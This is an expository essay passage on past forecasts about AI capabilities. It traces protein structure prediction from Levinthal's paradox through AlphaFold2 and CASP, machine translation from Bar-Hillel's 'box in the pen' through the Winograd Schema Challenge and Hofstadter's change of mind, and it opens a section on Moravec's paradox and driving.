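Pierce was right that listeners rely on knowing what people are likely to say, and largely right that a machine would have to do something similar. Successful recognisers since the 1970s have used such knowledge along with the sound. But he wrongly assumed that only a native speaker's intelligence could supply it. Microsoft's 2016 system processed each utterance separately, so it lacked the general sense of the conversation that Pierce considered essential. Statistics about word sequences were still enough for it to match transcribers who heard the same isolated clips.

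Pierce's forecast held up better than his argument. "Far away" has no deadline, but it took 28 years after his letter for a popular dictation program to accept continuous speech, and 47 for a machine to match professionals at transcribing telephone conversations. Not all of those years are evidence for him, because his letter drove researchers out of the field and must have caused some of the delay. His advice to wait until science had laid the foundations turned out badly. Liberman credits the progress to decades of small improvements that researchers measured on shared tests, largely without the scientific understanding that Pierce had asked for first.

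A defender of Pierce could reply that Switchboard is a narrow test and that he was writing about a *general* typewriter. The models that can follow one story while another plays over it have learned an enormous amount about language, so they may meet his condition rather than refute it. This is plausible for Gemini, which can answer questions about what it hears, but much less so for Parakeet, which only transcribes. Parakeet has 600 million adjustable values and learned from about 120,000 hours of English speech, or roughly fourteen years of continuous audio. It beat the listeners in noise by more than nine percentage points.

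## Predicting the shapes of proteins, 1969 to 2026

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds. Most chains fold within seconds into a compact shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the cell. Predicting a protein's structure means working out where its atoms end up, given only the order of its amino acids. Christian Anfinsen, who won a Nobel Prize in 1972, showed that this should be possible in principle. When he unfolded a protein and then restored its normal surroundings, it returned to the same shape, so the order of the amino acids must contain the information that determines the shape.

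A reliable prediction method would save much laboratory work, since measuring one structure can take years. Biologists have identified more than 200 million protein sequences but have measured only about 200,000 structures, according to the Nobel Committee for Chemistry's *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024).

### Levinthal's count

The best-known reason for pessimism comes from *How to Fold Graciously*, a talk by the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal (1969). He considered a protein of 150 amino acids whose chain can rotate in 300 places. He estimated that it had 10^300 possible shapes, which corresponds to ten settings for each rotation. A protein that folds in a few seconds could try at most about 10^8 of them.

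People now usually quote a smaller version of the sum. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, took a chain with 100 bonds between amino acids and gave each bond three possible states. If the protein tries 10^13 shapes a second, or about 3 × 10^20 a year, trying them all takes

$$\frac{3^{100}}{3\times10^{20}}\approx\frac{5\times10^{47}}{3\times10^{20}}\sim10^{27}\ \text{years}$$

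The universe is only about 10^10 years old.

The calculation rules out blind search, whether by a protein or a computer, but not prediction. Levinthal concluded that proteins do not search blindly, and thought that neighbouring amino acids quickly form stable arrangements that guide how the rest of the chain folds. He was already trying to predict structures by computer, and hoped that more X-ray measurements would show which local arrangements matter most.

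Zwanzig and his colleagues showed how little guidance a protein needs. In their model each bond is either right or wrong, and a wrong one costs some energy *U*. The average time to get every bond right is roughly

$$\tau\approx\frac{(1+K)^{N}}{N k_0},\qquad K=\nu\,e^{-U/kT}$$

where *N* is the number of bonds, *ν* the number of wrong states for each, *k*₀ the rate at which right bonds go wrong, and *kT* the typical energy of random thermal motion. With 100 bonds, two wrong states and no energy cost, *K* is 2 and the top of the fraction is 3^100. If a wrong bond costs just 2*kT*, *K* drops to 0.27 and the top of the fraction to about 10^10. At the rates Zwanzig and colleagues assumed, the protein then folds in about a second.

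Many scientists nevertheless thought the huge number of possible shapes put prediction out of reach. *AI revolutions in biology*, a 2021 commentary, reports that the field had considered prediction "an intractable problem" for this reason. Two Harvard researchers, Ngo and Marks, had explained why this complexity argument, based on the size of the search space, fails in *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction* (1991). They compared two puzzles about a street map. The first asks for a walk that uses every street exactly once, and the second asks for a round trip that visits every junction exactly once. Both have an astronomical number of candidate routes. Leonhard Euler found a quick method for the first in the eighteenth century, but nobody has found one for the second, which is NP-hard.

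### A proof with a proviso

Ngo and Marks found a better argument for the difficulty of prediction. They proved that finding the lowest-energy shape of a chain molecule is NP-hard for a typical energy formula. They started from the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For example, the numbers 1, 3 and 2 can be split this way because 1 + 2 = 3. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every list.

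They turned each list into an imaginary chain of carbon atoms. Each number became a straight stretch of that length, and the chain could change direction only where two stretches met. They fixed the chain's two ends so far apart that every stretch had to run in one of two directions, and positioned the ends so that the chain fitted only if the total length running each way was equal. For the list above, the stretch of length 3 runs one way and the other two run the other way. A program that could quickly find the best shape for every such chain would therefore solve every partition problem.

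Ngo and Marks wrote that a fast, exact method for proteins could still exist if it exploited "protein-specific properties" that their artificial chains lacked. One candidate was the tight packing of atoms in real proteins, which leaves only very small gaps. This packing excludes most of the shapes in Levinthal's count, but nobody knew whether it made the problem easier in the formal sense.

The chemist Martin Karplus (1997) pointed out that the hardness results also depend on interactions between distant parts of the chain. The problem would not be NP-hard if each amino acid could find its place independently of the others. The model with the energy penalty assumes this independence, so it explains how folding can be fast but does not answer Ngo and Marks. The main question about later hardness proofs concerning human-like AI is also whether the hard cases are the ones that matter.

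### Blind tests

Since 1994 the field has had an unusually good test of its progress, called CASP (the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Every two years, the organisers publish the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories will soon determine or have not yet made public. Research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures. Nobody can tune a program to match those structures, because they are not available when the predictions are made.

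The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the measured one and count how many amino acids fall within a certain distance of their correct positions. They usually do this for four distances and take the average:

$$\text{GDT}=\frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

Here *P*₁ is the percentage within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom), *P*₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. If 60% are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all within 8, the score is about 84. CASP's co-founder John Moult considers a score of about 90 competitive with experiment, because measured structures contain errors too.

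For over twenty years the best average score on the hardest targets, which resemble no known structure, stayed below 40. Some researchers tried to copy the mechanism by simulating the forces on every atom as a protein folds. In 1998 Duan and Kollman simulated a chain of 36 amino acids folding into roughly the right shape, and in 2010 Shaw and colleagues folded several small proteins correctly. The simulations needed too much computing to be used on larger proteins.

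A more useful clue came from evolution. Suppose two amino acids with opposite charges touch in the folded protein. If a mutation reverses one charge, the two repel each other, and a second mutation that reverses the other charge can restore the attraction. The two positions therefore tend to change together across hundreds of related proteins from different species. Researchers knew this in the 1990s, but their methods confused direct contacts with indirect ones. If position A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, even when they are far apart.

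Better statistics separated the two kinds of link, and in 2016 the best groups got over 45% of their predicted contacts right. In 2018 the figure reached 70%, mainly because of convolutional networks like those that had transformed image recognition. A table of distances between amino acids resembles a picture, so the same kind of network can learn its patterns. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which came first that year, predicted such a table and then adjusted a chain until its distances matched the table. The best score on the hardest targets rose to about 60.

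DeepMind rebuilt AlphaFold for the 2020 round. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) reports a median score of 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 on the hardest. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who had assessed the entries, called AlphaFold an "astonishing breakthrough" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). Outside the contest, AlphaFold's models allowed Andrei Lupas's laboratory to solve the structure of a protein it had been stuck on for nearly ten years.

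### How AlphaFold2 works

The program of 2020, known as AlphaFold2, goes from a sequence to a structure in five main steps:

1. It searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences in a table, with a row for each protein and a column for each position in the chain.
2. It sets up a second table, with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the chain, to hold its estimates of how they lie relative to each other.
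3. A part of the network called the Evoformer updates both tables many times, using each to improve the other. Two columns that change together suggest that a pair is close, and a better idea of which pairs are close helps the network to interpret the other columns.
4. A second part, the structure module, uses the pair table and the original sequence to place the chain in three-dimensional space.
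5. The program repeats the process to refine its answer, and estimates how reliable each part of the structure is.

The Evoformer relies on attention, a technique from language processing in which a network learns which parts of its input matter most. AlphaFold2 also predicts atomic positions directly, whereas the 2018 version predicted distances and a separate procedure built the structure from them. Training could therefore adjust the whole network to bring the final structure closer to the measured one.

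None of these steps follows a protein as it folds or tries out shapes from Levinthal's list, so the necessity step of the complexity argument was wrong to require them. AlphaFold2 does not contradict Ngo and Marks either, because it does not guarantee the lowest-energy shape and does not have to fold their carbon chains.

### What evolution made easy

Evolution may have made the problem easier by selecting chains that fold well, unlike most random ones. Levinthal suspected this difference in 1969, when he said he would answer "Probably not" to the question of whether a random chain of 150 amino acids must have a unique fold. The successful simulations of small proteins support the evolutionary explanation, since they used no information from related sequences.

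It matters that a chain has been selected for folding well, but people can make the selection instead of nature. In 2003 David Baker's group designed Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold that nobody had seen in nature and a sequence unlike any known protein's. Its X-ray structure matched the design.

The other possibility is that evolution mainly helped by leaving behind millions of related sequences for programs to compare. These sequences gave AlphaFold2 information that a protein does not use when it folds. The rise in accuracy from 2016 to 2018 fits this explanation well. So do the results of *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026), which tested whether general-purpose coding agents can predict structures. The agents did reasonably well with databases of sequences and structures, but much worse without them. The experiment does not show which of the two databases mattered more.

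Some evidence also suggests that AlphaFold2 can work with few related sequences. It accurately predicted the structure of ORF8, a coronavirus protein, even though DeepMind notes that very few related sequences were available. In the 2024 round of CASP, the number of related sequences made little difference to accuracy, but hardly any of the targets had very few.

The two explanations are compatible. Selection for good folding probably made a fast method possible, and the related sequences made it much easier to find one. Only the help from related sequences depends on having a large family of natural examples to compare, which some problems lack.

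### Decades early, or on schedule

The structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said that the 2020 result came "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". DeepMind had an interest in quoting this remark in its own announcement, but *AI revolutions in biology* also reports that most people in the field had not expected a solution in their lifetimes. Both accounts describe expectations recalled after the event, and neither records who had forecast what, or how confidently.

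Some experts had been much more optimistic. Dill, Ozkan and colleagues wrote in *The protein folding problem* (2007) that structure prediction "has now become quite good", and described folding as "once regarded as a grand challenge". In 2008, *Science* published leading researchers' views under the title "Problem Solved* (*sort of)", according to the UCSF School of Pharmacy's *Predicting protein shape*.

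Both groups had evidence for their view. Progress had been steady on the many proteins that have a relative whose structure is already known, which a program can use as a template. But nine years after the optimistic review, the best score on targets without a template was still below 40. A forecaster who extrapolated from that trend in 2016 would have expected a much longer wait than the four years it took.

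The 1969 forecast of "not soon" did well, since 51 years passed before a machine matched laboratory measurements for most single proteins. The field was missing data, such as the X-ray measurements Levinthal hoped for. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, held only a few hundred until the 1990s, and AlphaFold2 learned from about 170,000. The size of the search space, which Levinthal's famous number described, does not explain the wait, since training AlphaFold2 took a few weeks on hardware equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors, which DeepMind called relatively modest.

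### Still unsolved

*Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era*, a 2025 review, divides the protein folding problem into three questions: which forces favour the final shape, how the chain reaches it so quickly, and what the shape is. AlphaFold2 answered the last of these for most single proteins. Its success does not refute anyone who said in 1969 that machines would not soon explain the path a protein takes, because a program can predict the final shape correctly without showing how the chain reaches it.

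Predictions of single protein chains have little room left to improve. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' account of the 2024 round, reports almost no gain in accuracy since 2022, probably because most predictions already matched the measured structures as closely as measurement error allows. Some predictions helped laboratories correct minor errors in their structures. The remaining failures were mostly on large proteins. Of the 21 targets or parts of targets on which the best score was below 90, only three came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids.

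Many proteins have more than one working shape, and programs predict these much less accurately. Ten targets in 2024 had several distinct shapes, and the assessors counted five partial successes. Only one of those included an accurate model of a shape nobody had seen before. Some stretches of protein have no settled shape. For one flexible link six amino acids long, none of 35 entries came close to matching both kinds of laboratory measurement.

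Programs struggle to predict how antibodies bind to their targets. An antibody is a protein that the immune system makes to bind to a specific target, such as part of a virus. When two proteins have worked together for millions of years, mutations in one tend to match mutations in the other, and a program can use this pattern to work out where they touch. An antibody and its target usually have no such history, which Kryshtafovych and colleagues think is the likely reason for the difficulty. The most successful group in 2024 combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method, and still did poorly on three of eight antibody complexes. Across all types of protein complex, more than 30% of test cases were very difficult, and each group got only about a quarter of those right, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.

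The organisers made immune complexes a separate category for the next round, CASP17, whose conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. CASP (2026) described the previous results as suggesting "a performance plateau" and chose categories where deep learning had yet to succeed. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, say that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best candidate. The report gives rankings but no accuracy scores, and a team can come first in a category that everyone finds hard, so it is unclear whether the antibody problem is much closer to being solved.

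The sharpest contrast is with RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA that can also fold into working shapes. In 2024 groups tried to predict the structures of 42 RNA targets. When there was no similar known structure to copy, almost all the predictions were poor, and deep learning did no better than traditional methods. Programs usually found the standard pairings between RNA's units but missed the unusual ones that help determine the overall shape. In one typical case, the closest prediction contained none of the six unusual pairs in the measured structure.

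Counting possible shapes, as Levinthal did, gives an enormous number for RNA as well as for proteins, so the count cannot explain why programs succeeded with proteins and not with RNA. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say RNA may be inherently harder to predict because its units interact differently, but they think the main reason is more likely that programs have far fewer measured structures to learn from. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. The comparison between RNA and proteins is imperfect, though, because most RNA molecules probably have no single stable shape to predict.

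Better methods seem able to make up for some of the missing data. Zhang (2026) reported in July, in *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构*, that RNAbpFlow, a program from Virginia Tech, predicted 12 of 14 RNA targets correctly in a blind test, while AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold2, predicted 8. RNAbpFlow needs only the RNA's own sequence and a list of which units pair up, not a database of related sequences. Programs that use related sequences still do better on larger RNAs. In *RNA Puzzles*, a talk on another long-running series of blind tests, Miao (2026) listed unusual pairings and overall packing among what recent programs still get wrong.

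## Translating and understanding language, 1960 to 2026

AlphaFold2 learned from a public archive of measured protein structures. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who later said that no machine would ever beat the world chess champion, argued that translators rely on knowledge of the world that nobody could put in an archive. He had become the first full-time researcher in machine translation in 1951, at MIT.

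### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Bar-Hillel imagined a story in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator into most languages has to choose one meaning. Readers choose the playpen at once because they know a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

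Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped to start machine translation, thought that enough of the surrounding text would settle the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for an intelligent reader. Neighbouring words can mislead a program. For example, if it chooses the French word for a writing pen whenever "inkstand" is nearby, it will translate "the pen was in the inkstand" correctly but mistranslate "the inkstand was in the pen", where "pen" means an enclosure.

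Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that the machine should be given the missing knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical", since the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. People know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People work out such facts when they need them. Bar-Hillel allowed that a machine might do so too, but nobody had seriously proposed how.

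This is a complexity argument based on the broad knowledge that translation requires, and Bar-Hillel drew a modest practical conclusion from it. He admitted that such sentences might not occur in a whole scientific article, and he favoured machines that worked with a human editor. He wrote that fully automatic translation of high quality would not come "in the foreseeable future". Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and said it seemed quite certain that machine translation, even of scientific texts, would "never approach" the quality of qualified translators.

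### The ALPAC report

Oettinger (1963), a former translation researcher at Harvard, broadly agreed with this critique. He then joined the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the US government set up in 1964 under John Pierce, who later wrote the letter against speech recognition. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help and that none would soon. In one test, readers of unedited machine translations of Russian physics papers worked 21% more slowly and scored 29% lower on comprehension than readers of human translations.

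The committee argued partly on economic grounds. One government service used only about 300 of its 4,000 contract translators in an average month, so there was no shortage for machines to relieve (Hutchins 1996, *ALPAC*). The committee's report also quoted Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT. He thought the field had hit a "semantic barrier" and that a machine would have to understand what it was translating, but he was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day.

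Hutchins credits the ALPAC report with ending substantial US funding for some twenty years. But Nelson (1967) noted in *Science* that the agencies had already been losing faith and cutting funds for four or five years. The Georgetown University project, which the report singled out for criticism, had received no money since 1963, while a project at the University of Texas continued until 1975. As with Pierce's letter on speech, the pessimism itself caused some of the long wait that followed.

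Around 1990, the IBM group that had rebuilt speech recognition around word counts did the same for translation, using Canadian parliamentary debates in English and French. Google switched its translation service to neural networks in 2016.

### Trophies and suitcases

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque turned Bar-Hillel's kind of example into a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first such sentence. The best-known pair is:

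- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

The machine has to identify what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. This requires the same knowledge of containers and sizes as the toy box story.

The pairing was meant to defeat tricks, and the examiner uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun, or relies on any other clue outside the changed word, gives the same answer to both sentences and so scores 50% on average. The rules also excluded pairs that word associations could settle. For example, a pair with a racing car overtaking a school bus because "it was going so fast" would be excluded, since "racing car" and "fast" often appear together. According to *A Data-Driven Metric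 of Hardness for WSC Sentences* (2018), Levesque thought access to a large body of text would probably not help much.

That turned out to be wrong. The only formal contest, held in 2016, used a related set of pronoun problems. The organisers' page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, reports a top score of 58%, too low for a prize. The table shows later results on 273 of the original sentences and on WinoGrande, a harder collection, with figures from *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues built WinoGrande because even expert-written schemas contained statistical patterns that a program could exploit (*WINOGRANDE*, 2019).

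| Year | System | Original sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules and searches for relevant facts | 57.1% | – |
| 2018 | Small language model | 63.7% | – |
| 2019 | GPT-2, no special training | 70.7% | – |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, no special training | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| 2021 | T5, trained on several similar tests | – | 91.3% |
| – | People | 92.1% | 94% |

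The human score on the original sentences comes from a test on about half of the collection. Special training evidently helped a good deal. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023 after seeing only a few examples. The specially trained model of 2021 scored higher.

Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the challenge with Levesque, helped write the 2022 account. They and their colleagues concluded that they had been wrong to assume that a machine needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, just because people use it. This meant giving up the necessity step. They also thought that the defeat showed little about common sense. Models that chose the right noun often could not pick out the right explanation. When other researchers scored the test more strictly and removed leftover clues, accuracy fell sharply. Some of the answers may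 also have been in the models' enormous training texts.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had warned Davis of this in a February 2011 email, saying he expected the challenge to produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the sentences without any understanding. He was right that programs would pass the test without convincing its designers that they understood the sentences. But the winning technique was not limited to one kind of sentence, since GPT-3 came close to the human score without being trained specifically on pronoun problems.

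Later models were still somewhat fragile. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) tested models up to Llama 3.1 (2024) and found that they did well on standard tests but often failed after slight changes of context that would not trouble a person.

### How a model separates two pens

A modern language model predicts the next word, as IBM's speech recogniser did, but from all the words so far instead of the last two. Its training loss is the same as for a network that labels photographs, added up over the text:

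$$L=-\sum_{t}\ln P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where *w*ₜ is the word at position *t*. Nobody tells the model what "pen" means. But suppose that in some training text, Bar-Hillel's sentence is followed by "John climbed over the rail". If the model's internal values at "pen" fit a playpen, it might give "rail" a probability of 2%, for a loss of 3.9. If they fit a writing tool, it might give 0.01%, for a loss of 9.2. (These figures are invented.) Training moves the weights towards the smaller loss, and therefore towards telling the two pens apart.

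The model does this by giving each word a list of numbers, called a vector. Every "pen" starts with the same vector apart from a code for its position. Each layer then uses attention, the technique that AlphaFold2 borrowed, to mix in information from earlier words. In simplified form,

$$x_{\text{pen}}'=x_{\text{pen}}+\sum_j a_j\,Vx_j$$

where *x*ⱼ is the vector of an earlier word, *a*ⱼ is the share of attention it receives and *V* is a table of learned weights. If "toy", "box" and "in" receive large shares, they can push the vector towards the playpen. Because the vectors also carry word order, "the pen was in the box" gives a different result from "the box was in the pen", so the model can avoid the mistake in Bar-Hillel's inkstand example.

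The knowledge about sizes comes from the text itself, which describes pens in boxes and boxes in rooms millions of times. Even simple word vectors contain some of it. In 2022 Gabriel Grand and colleagues drew a line through such vectors from words like "small" to words like "large". They found that the positions of animal names along the line roughly matched people's judgements of the animals' sizes.

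Bar-Hillel was therefore probably right that a translator needs something like knowledge of relative sizes. He was wrong about the delay because he assumed that people would have to write an encyclopedia for the machine, when the text they had been writing for each other already contained that knowledge. Current chatbots interpret his sentence correctly, but, as with the Obama photograph, they may be repeating an explanation from their training text.

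A better test is the one Bar-Hillel set, translation as good as a qualified translator's with no editor. In March 2018 Microsoft researchers reported that judges rated their system's translations of Chinese news sentences about as highly as professional ones. When Samuel Läubli and colleagues had professional translators compare whole articles, the translators preferred the human versions. The title of the 2024 findings from the field's main annual contest still says that machine translation "is not solved yet". Bar-Hillel's forecast about the "foreseeable future" was a good one, since it held for 58 years even if the 2018 result counts as a pass. The 1962 forecast that machines would "never approach" a qualified translator's standard was a bad one.

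### Hofstadter changes his mind

In *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, published two months before Microsoft's announcement, Hofstadter (2018) tested the service's new neural version with a sentence about a couple who have his car and her car, his towels and her towels. French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so the program wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture" and lost the distinction between his and hers. Its translation of a German passage did not show that one sentence was about female scholars. Its translation of a Chinese memoir described a man who supervised graduate students as a graduate student.

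Hofstadter said that he translates by way of ideas. He reads a passage, lets it call up scenes and memories, then looks for words in the other language. He argued that Google's program went from words to words and was "all about bypassing or circumventing" understanding. In a Q&A with Quartz, he added that making a beautiful text equally beautiful in another language was "way out of the domain" of the program.

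Hofstadter's examples were fair. Even a critical reply, *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), agreed that the program usually fell short of good human translators. But the examples were evidence about one program in one year, and Hofstadter took its mistakes as signs of what the whole approach lacked. Later models built on the same approach can handle his example of the couple and their towels. He judged GPT-3 in much the same way. *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* quotes him as writing that there were "no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes".

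By June 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind. In an interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he recalled that he once expected machines to need hundreds of years to get anywhere near the human mind. He listed translation among the goals that had seemed unreachable but had since been achieved, and said that AI might very soon be far more intelligent than people. He also doubted the argument's claim about complexity, saying that perhaps the mind is not so "impenetrably complex" as he had imagined.

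Hofstadter still did not admire the models. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* reports his view that it is a deep mistake to treat systems with no experience of the world outside text as reliable authorities on it. This view is consistent with the interview, since a system can be powerful and still be a poor authority.

### Whether the models understand

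Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an underwater cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate their messages from the patterns alone. When one islander, facing a bear, asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never connected any word to a thing.

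An experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues in 2022 suggests that such a system can learn more than Bender and Koller allowed. They trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from written lists of moves, without showing it a board. They could still read the position of the pieces from the network's internal values. When they altered those values to represent a different board, its predictions changed to match. The network had evidently built a model of what the text described. However, Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, and the moves completely determine the board, whereas a text about bears and sticks does not completely determine the situation it describes.

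In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense. Much of the disagreement is about whether understanding means performing in a certain way or also requires experience, and no translation test can settle that. Forecasters don't need to answer this question to predict when machines will do a translator's job.

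### Chomsky's test sentence

The linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull made more specific claims in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an essay in The New York Times on 8 March 2023. They wrote that programs like ChatGPT cannot explain the rules of English syntax and so may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can talk to John. A program might take it to mean that John will not talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something.

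Readers who tried the sentence on ChatGPT got the correct reading. Current models routinely give it too, and can explain that the missing object of "talk to" is John. Gašper Beguš and colleagues tested this ability more thoroughly with sentences they had written themselves, and found that OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, could correctly diagram the structure of complicated sentences. The essay said only that programs "may well" make the mistake, so the correct answers do not strictly refute it, but they do undermine its reason for expecting the mistake.

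The essay also claimed that these programs learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages equally easily, whereas children can learn only the possible ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by making a series of artificial languages from 100 million words of English. They shuffled the words of each sentence in some, reversed them in others, and in one moved the ending that marks a verb's agreement four words further on. No known human language has a rule that counts words like this. They then trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on each language and measured how well it predicted new text.

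GPT-2 learned ordinary English best, did slightly worse on the counting rule, and did much worse on the random shuffles. The counting rule is a fairer test than the shuffles, which are weak evidence because randomness makes text harder for any learner to predict. A ten-word sentence can be arranged in 10! orders, so a random order can add up to ln 10!, or about 15, to its loss.

Two follow-ups in 2025 reached different conclusions. Xiulin Yang and colleagues tested GPT-2 on twelve languages from four families and found that it could largely, but not perfectly, separate real languages from impossible ones. Imry Ziv and colleagues tested a wider range of languages and alterations and found that GPT-2 usually learned the impossible version just as easily. The claim that impossible languages are equally easy to learn is therefore wrong for some of them and may be nearly right for others. All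 of these experiments used a small model from 2019.

### A child's hundred million words

The evidence better supports the essay's claim that people learn language from small amounts of information. A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 95 million by the age of 13. Kocijan and colleagues mention models trained on half a trillion words, about 5,000 times as many. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on some 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is perhaps 11 trillion words, which the child would need about 1.5 million years to hear.

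BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, measures how much of this gap comes from inefficient training. Entrants may use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division, and much of the text is transcribed speech or writing for children. One of the tests measures which sentence a model rates as more probable in pairs like "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The 2023 winner chose the grammatical sentence about 85% of the time, compared with about 89% for an individual person, and its overall score beat those of models trained on trillions of words.

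So a machine can learn most English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. But the winner went through its text a great many times, which a child cannot do. In the 2024 contest, the best predictor of an entry's score was the amount of computing its makers used, so the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text in 2025. Grammar is also only part of what a 13-year-old can do with language. None of these small models can hold a conversation as a 13-year-old can, and the larger models that can were all trained on vastly more text.

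The comparison is unfair to machines in one respect, because children also see and touch what people are talking about. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera worn by a single child. The network picked the right picture out of four for a word such as "ball" 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Children may also have a head start from evolution, as Chomsky has long argued, whereas the networks begin with random weights.

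People still learn far more efficiently than machines, and nobody has shown how to close the gap. This gap did not delay translation between English and French, because trillions of machine-readable words were available. It matters more for languages with little written text. Most tests do not measure the problem, since, as *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) points out, a high score on WinoGrande shows progress only in English.

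## Driving and handling objects, 1988 to 2026

Translation programs could learn from existing text, but hardly anyone writes down how to pick up an egg or judge a gap in traffic, and machines have been slow to match such skills. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that people would still do construction, repair, cleaning and transport even if computers soon took over most informational work (Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*).

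### Moravec's paradox

Moravec had described the problem in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox. His essay *The Universal Robot* (1991) describes the shock in the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. Their reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

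Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these skills so well that they feel effortless. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he suspected that it seems difficult only because people are still bad at it.

This explanation combines two separate claims. The first is that people underestimate the work involved in seeing and moving because they do it unconsciously, which would account for the optimism of Papert's summer project on vision. The second is that the longer evolution has refined a skill, the harder it is for machines to copy. That predicts which skills machines will match last, but nobody seems to have tested it on a fair sample of tasks. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has pointed out that AI researchers take little interest in tasks that are easy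 for both people and machines, or hard for both. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they will look paradoxical whatever their evolutionary history.

The dates for other skills fit the forecast poorly. Vision evolved long before language, but machines did not clearly take longer to match people at labelling photographs than at translating news.

Moravec thought the old skills needed far more computation than reasoning does, but his estimates of the brain's computing power led him to expect capable robots within decades. In the mid-1990s, the computers available to roboticists became about a hundred times faster. *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his 2004 review of his own forecasts, credits this with letting robots drive long distances at speed. In 1995 a car built by Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove to Denmark, more than 1,600 km, with the computer in control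 for about 95% of the way.

### A left turn across traffic

Most of that trip was on motorways. The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who studied which jobs computers could take over, thought city driving was much harder. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), they observed that nobody had yet programmed a machine to cross a crowded room and choose an apple from a bowl, which a four-year-old can do. They explained their best-known example, a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic, in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2005), a paper adapted from the book.

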